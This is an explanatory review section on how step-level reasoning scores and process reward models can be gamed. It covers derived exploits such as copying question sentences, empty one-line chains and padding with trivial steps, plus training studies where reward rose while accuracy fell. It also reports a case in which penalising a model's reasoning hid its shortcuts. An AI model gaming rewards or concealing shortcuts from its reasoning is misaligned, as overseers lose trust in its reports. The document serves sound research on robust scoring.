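An error that leaves the answer correct may not matter to someone who needs only the answer. If a model solves an equation, the user can substitute the solution back in, and if it passes that check, an error in the working does them no harm. The slip in the final check of the transformation problem is also harmless to such a user, since the answer did not depend on it.

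This argument is weaker when the user will rely on the same method again. *TRUST* (2026) gives a constructed medical example in which two chains calculate the same correct risk score and recommend the same treatment, but one contains four errors that cancel out for this patient. The same method could give the wrong recommendation for a patient with different characteristics. Nwadike and colleagues note that a wrong step can also cause harm despite a right answer in debugging, teaching and software agents. A student may learn the wrong method, and an agent may act on a false intermediate result before it reaches the final answer.

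Errors in the steps also matter when nobody can check the answer. In the *Reasoning Jury* data, 98.8% of the chains that the panel did not fault (1,031 of 1,043) had the right answer, compared with 57.6% of the 877 chains that it did fault. Some of this difference may come from judges working out the answers themselves, but a user without an answer key would still have good reason to distrust a faulted chain.

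When Wang and colleagues showed the model descriptions of the faults and had it try again, it corrected 181 of 372 wrong answers but changed 18 of 505 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy across all 1,920 chains rose from 80.0% to 88.5%.

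## Training a model to maximise step scores

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write whatever earns a high reward. In a common version, the model writes several attempts at a problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If the reward is a step score, training favours any text that scores well, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Reward hacking is when the reward rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, adding step scores to the reward lowered accuracy, and using them only as a filter worked better.

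### What the formulas permit

Some ways to get a high score follow directly from the formulas. The examples in this part are derivations, not results of experiments.

ROSCOE's Faithfulness-Step averages how closely each step matches its nearest sentence in the question. A sentence has a cosine of 1 with itself, so a copied sentence has an alignment of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and a chain of copied sentences gets a perfect score. For the pencil problem, that chain would be:

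1. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 5 boxes.
2. How many pencils remain?

Chain A, whose working is correct, scored 0.775 in the earlier illustration. The copy also gets 1 on Info-Step, because every sentence of the question has an exact match in the chain, and on Info-Chain, because the chain as a whole is identical to the question. Copying each sentence once avoids the zero that Repetition-Step gives to exact duplicates. Golovneva and colleagues assume that the last step of a chain is its final answer, but none of these formulas checks that there is one.

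Scores that only penalise errors have a different loophole, because they favour chains that claim nothing. Suppose a perfect scorer gives a chain 1 if it contains no errors and 0 otherwise. If each step a model writes has an independent 0.9 probability of being right, its ten-step solutions score 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 on average. The sentence "This problem needs careful thought" scores 1 every time. On harder problems, where each step has a 0.7 probability of being right, the average for ten-step solutions falls to 0.03. Even with a perfect scorer, empty text therefore has the greatest advantage on problems the model cannot solve.

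ReCEval's information gain looks like a remedy, since an empty sentence does not help to predict the answer. But its worst-step rule favours short chains. Suppose the predictor gives the chain's answer a probability of 0.01 before reading any steps. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the gains of all the steps add up to at most log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits. The worst step cannot have more than the average gain:

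worst gain in a chain of n steps ≤ 6.64/n bits

A ten-step chain can therefore score at most 0.66, while a chain that states its answer in a single step can score up to 6.64, whether or not the answer is right. This calculation assumes that the predictor is given all the earlier steps. Prasad and colleagues gave it only the last two, which changes the limit, but a bare answer can still score well.

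### Which scores would catch chain D

A score that tracks support for the answer should be low for chain D, which gives the right answer without any working.

| Scores | What they measure | Likely effect on chain D |
|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE's faithfulness and informativeness scores | Similarity to the question | High, because the first line is almost a copy |
| ROSCOE's two consistency scores and ReCEval's | Contradictions | High, because both lines are true |
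| ROSCOE's repetition scores | Similarity between steps | Low only if the two lines resemble each other |
| ROSCOE's perplexity and grammar scores | Fluency | No penalty for the missing working |
| ReCEval's two correctness scores within a step | Support for each conclusion | Probably low, because of the first line |
| ReCEval's information gain | Help in predicting the answer | Probably high |

ReCEval would catch chain D with its within-step scores, but more or less by accident. The program that splits sentences would probably treat "The shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils" as a premise and "sells 5 boxes" as the conclusion. Having 12 boxes does not imply selling 5, so the strict score would be low for a reason unrelated to the missing multiplication. A model could get round the check by writing, "The shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils, so the shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils." Every statement implies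 itself, so this step should score close to 1.

Both lines would probably have high information gain. The first supplies numbers that are missing from the predictor's input, since the formula as printed includes the earlier steps but not the question. The second states the answer. ROSCOE's Missing Step metric is the natural one for flagging this chain, but it needs a human-written solution.

These loopholes do harm only if a model learns to exploit them during training. Prasad and colleagues used ROSCOE and ReCEval to choose one of 20 finished chains, which is a much weaker test than training because selection does not change what the model writes. Yu and colleagues trained models to raise Causal Importance or Sufficiency, which need no step labels, and the scores rose while accuracy stayed about the same. Stronger evidence of gaming comes from process reward models, which are trained on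 labelled steps.

### Training against two process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME. Its only reward was a process reward model's score, and the researchers tracked the accuracy of its final answers separately. They ran the training with two scorers:

- Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the reward was its score for the last step.
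- Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the scorer from Zhang and colleagues, looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest score of any step.

With the Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Tiwari and colleagues describe the resulting chains as elaborate but flawed.

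With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematical error, so a scorer that penalises only errors does not mark it down. Ordinary training had produced the empty chain derived above. The same scorer had reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, but every solution there makes a real attempt at the problem, so that result did not show how it would score a response that makes no attempt.

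Tiwari and colleagues also found that optimised strings of tokens could raise the small Skywork scorer's ratings of flawed solutions, but had little effect on two larger scorers, including the Qwen one.

### How much of the gain was style

A rising score could mean that the model's reasoning had improved without yet producing the right answers. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the Skywork-trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which were not in its training data. Rewording keeps the mathematics the same, so any drop in the score should come from losing phrasing that had raised it.

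| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, a drop of 0.169, so style accounts for 43% of the gain. The other 57% could come from better reasoning, or from content that the scorer rates highly without good reason, such as extra calculations that lead nowhere.

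The estimate of 43% lacks a control, because the researchers do not report how rewording affects the untrained model's scores. If rewording lowered those scores by 0.05, only about 0.12 of the drop would come from phrasing learned in training, and the share would be 30%. The 43% estimate could also be too low, because a reworded solution may keep some of the favoured style.

Ordinary solutions do not appear to share this sensitivity. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench and measured the average change in score, this time with the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer.

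| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to a step | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
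| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording lowered the scores of the trained model's solutions by 0.169 and those of ordinary solutions by only 0.02. Part of the difference could come from the size of the scorer, but training also reinforces whatever phrasing scores well, including phrasing that ordinary solutions seldom contain. A scorer can therefore give stable scores when ordinary solutions are reworded and still reward style once a model is trained against it.

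The results for unrelated questions are unreliable because the paper's text and appendix contradict each other. According to the text, the Skywork scorer reliably detects the mismatch, with most changes around −0.8, while the Qwen scorer mostly misses it. But the averages in the appendix show a larger drop for Qwen. The appendix also gives Skywork's average change as −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about one solution in six could have a change of −0.8 or lower. The paper's suggestion that the two scorers have complementary strengths rests partly on this comparison.

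### Was the model too weak?

A model with 1.5 billion parameters has little chance of solving AIME problems, so its accuracy would probably have stayed low under any reward. Tiwari and colleagues do not report a comparison run that rewarded correct answers. Their experiment therefore shows that step scores can rise to near their maximum without any improvement in accuracy, but not that they prevented the model from learning.

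Weak models may also be more prone to gaming. *Kevin* (2025), in which researchers trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors, reports that reward hacking typically emerges when a task is too hard for the model. A common training formula helps to explain this:

weight of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts. One uses a trick and gets 1, while the seven honest attempts fail and get 0. The trick's weight is 0.875/0.33 = 2.65. If four of the honest attempts had also got 1, its weight would be 0.77, and training would reinforce those four just as strongly. In *Kevin*, using a stronger model reduced the hacking but did not end it. Some of the stronger model's programs rewrote only the simple operations and left the ones worth optimising unchanged.

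Other training runs with step scores have produced similar failures:

- *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to an overall verdict. The model began to split simple operations into many small steps. A solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with several intermediate calculations for a single addition.
- In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the rewards from two existing kinds of process reward model rose quickly while accuracy fell. The model's output became long and highly repetitive.
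- In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for resembling human ones. After long training, it repeated the same critique over and over. The reward for the critiques rose while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

A model can raise its share of correct steps by adding trivial ones. If 2 of 19 steps are wrong, the share is 17/19 = 89%. Adding 20 trivial but correct steps raises it to 37/39 = 95%, although both errors remain. The same research also found that a different reward led to solutions with only one step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists further studies in which trained models wrote either many needless steps or very few, without becoming more accurate.

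None of these failures depends on a single scorer or on AIME problems, so the weakness of the model in *Reward Under Attack* cannot explain all the evidence. But researchers are more likely to describe striking failures, so these examples do not show how often training on step scores fails.

### Edits that should leave the score unchanged

Researchers can also look for exploitable weaknesses without training a model. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, edited chains in ways that do not affect whether they are correct, and measured how the scores changed. They used three kinds of edit:

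- adding steps that restate earlier ones, such as "To summarise the progress so far"
- changing the order of steps that do not depend on each other
- adding words of confidence, such as "Clearly" or "By definition"

The chains came from a large Llama model's solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems. In half of them, the model had inserted one error near the middle and carried it through to a wrong answer. Removing unusable cases left 4,687 chains. The researchers measured the correlation between each scorer's ratings and the correctness of the final answers, before and after the edits. They also counted the chains whose scores rose by more than 10%.

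| Scorer | Correlation before | Drop after adding steps | Drop after reordering | Scores raised by adding steps | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
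| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B as a judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | – | – |

Added steps raised the most scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was also the best scorer on unedited chains. RLHFlow's scorer looks robust because its correlation with correctness was already too low to fall much. Words of confidence lowered the correlation by only 0.020 at most, which fits the results on PRMBench, where process reward models handled false statements about equally well with and without "Clearly".

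Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of added steps with a formula. If a chain has k steps with an average score of r, and m new steps have an average score of s, the average for the whole chain changes by

change = (m / (k + m)) × (s − r)

Suppose restatements score 0.8. Adding two of them to a flawed four-step chain with an average of 0.5 raises its average by (2/6) × 0.3 = 0.10. Adding two to a sound four-step chain with an average of 0.9 lowers its average by 0.03. The gap between the chains shrinks from 0.40 to 0.27, which makes the score less informative even if the average over all chains barely changes. Math-Shepherd's results show this pattern. The correlation fell by 0.128, while the average score fell by only 0.027.

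These results seem to conflict with those of Tiwari and colleagues, who found that the Qwen scorer hardly reacted to rewording or longer text. However, Tiwari and colleagues changed the wording inside the steps and used the lowest step score, while Shihab and colleagues changed the number and order of the steps and averaged all the step scores. Adding a step cannot raise the lowest score unless it also changes the scores of other steps, so the 47.6% applies to averaging, which Zhang and colleagues had found inferior. A developer who uses the lowest score avoids most of this problem but becomes more exposed to the empty chain.

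The figures for reordering may be too high. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited chains and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. At that rate, about 565 of the original 5,000 chains would have been invalid after reordering. The researchers removed only 313 chains in total, so some of the lower scores were probably justified. Under the 10% threshold, small changes to low scores also count, such as a rise from 0.10 to 0.12.

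*EST-PRM* involves no training, so it identifies loopholes without showing that training would lead a model to exploit them. The growth from 19 steps to 39 in *ScalePRM* suggests that training does lead a model to exploit the loophole for added steps, at least when the reward includes an average.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Training on a model's written reasoning can also change what the model leaves out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

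- Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. If the features of the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% figure therefore measures vocabulary and greatly overstates the fall in openly discussed shortcuts.

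Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the penalised run was small, not part of any released model, and not designed as an experiment.

A reward for error-free reasoning could have the same effect as the penalty, though the penalty was not one of the scores in the earlier sections. A model can raise such a reward by removing a fault or by removing the sentence that reveals it. For example, a model that guesses 56 and writes "I am not sure how to get this, but 56 looks right" would lose points for the admission. Deleting the admission would raise the score but make the chain less faithful to how the model reached its answer. Google uses the incident to explain why it does not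 penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Under that policy, developers can still score chains to monitor a model, as long as the scores don't affect its training.

### Combining scorers

Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process reward models that have different weaknesses, which might block the two exploits they found. The Qwen scorer gave the empty opening sentence 1.0, but a scorer that estimates the chance of success should give it a low score. The elaborate solutions that the Skywork scorer rated highly contain errors that the Qwen scorer might detect. How the scores are combined matters, because if the empty sentence scored 1.0 and 0.1, the average would be 0.55 but the minimum would be 0.1.

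The combination helps less if both scorers approve the same flawed chains. Suppose each scorer approves half of all flawed chains. If their mistakes are independent, a quarter of the flawed chains pass both, but if they make the same mistakes, half still do. Overcredit, the tendency to approve plausible wrong steps, is common among process reward models, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Training would also favour chains that exploit the scorers' shared weaknesses. Tiwari and colleagues did not test this by training a model against a combination.

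Shihab and colleagues tested a way to detect edited chains by combining two scores. They took the lower of Math-Shepherd's score and the Llama judge's, and flagged a chain if this was more than 10% above Math-Shepherd's score for the original. This caught 19% of the chains with added steps and 34% of the reordered ones, but also wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of unedited chains. A second method, which subtracted points for each step, caught 13% and 22% respectively.

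Both methods compare the edited chain with the original, which makes them hard to use in training because a model that has learned to pad its solutions writes only the padded version. The third method did not need the original, but it detected none of the edited chains. It was meant to flag scores outside the range of ordinary chains, and Shihab and colleagues explain that the edited chains' scores stayed within that range. As printed, the rule flags only unusually low scores, so it would have missed inflated scores even outside that range.

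### Adding answer checks

Checking the final answer removes the simplest exploits, because neither an empty chain nor an elaborate wrong solution gives the right answer. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with answer checks, though they did not test this either. The formula for combining them matters here too. Suppose the reward is half the step score plus half a point for a right answer. An empty chain with a step score of 1 gets 0.5, while honest attempts with an average step score of 0.3 that are right 4% of the time average only 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. If the two parts are multiplied instead, only a chain with a right answer can earn any reward, so the empty chain gets 0.

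Multiplication gives the model little to learn from when right answers are rare. If each attempt succeeds 4% of the time, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one right answer is only 1 − 0.96⁸ = 28%. In the other groups, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing. This may be acceptable, since a developer can choose easier problems, but multiplication still removes one of the main reasons to use step scores, which is to credit partial progress.

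*Linking Process to Outcome* takes a related approach, tying the reward for each step to the final outcome. The researchers report that training a model to maximise this reward did not produce the repetition and falling accuracy they saw with other process reward models. They were testing their own method, so a trial by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

Answer checks do not stop a model from reaching the right answer by unsound means. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses models that guess an answer and then verify it instead of deriving it. It conjectures that they do this because a reward for right answers makes guessing better than giving up, and it suggests a training experiment to test this. Chain D would pass an answer check, and if its near-copy of the question also got a high step score, multiplying the check result by the step score would give it a high reward.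 The marking schemes in *Curing Miracle Steps* give more protection here but, like answer checks, they are not reference-free.

Researchers often add narrower fixes after they notice a particular exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* has the scorer check first whether a critique repeats itself. *ScalePRM* links one exploit to missing limits on format and another to the lack of a penalty based on the number of steps. Fixes like these block behaviour that researchers have already seen, but further training may produce a different behaviour that raises the reward.

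### Testing a scorer by training against it

Tiwari and colleagues also recommend training a model against a scorer before anyone relies on the scorer. Their own results support this. The Qwen scorer was stable under rewording, resisted the optimised strings and did well on ProcessBench, yet a small model learned to get full marks from it within 100 training steps. It matters less here that the model was weak, because any model that raises its score without improving its reasoning has exposed a fault in the scorer.

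A test in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret. In *ScalePRM*, training against an outcome reward model ran smoothly for about 400 steps and then suddenly collapsed, so a 300-step test would have missed the problem. A stronger model might also find exploits that a weak one cannot. The test therefore has to run for at least as long as the planned training, use a model of similar ability, and include problems that model can sometimes solve.

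The test also needs a measure of success independent of the score. Tiwari and colleagues used final answers, which exposed both exploits because accuracy stayed near zero. Final answers would not expose a model that learned to write chains like D, since its accuracy could rise along with its score. To detect that, people would have to label steps in chains sampled before and after training, without knowing which were which.
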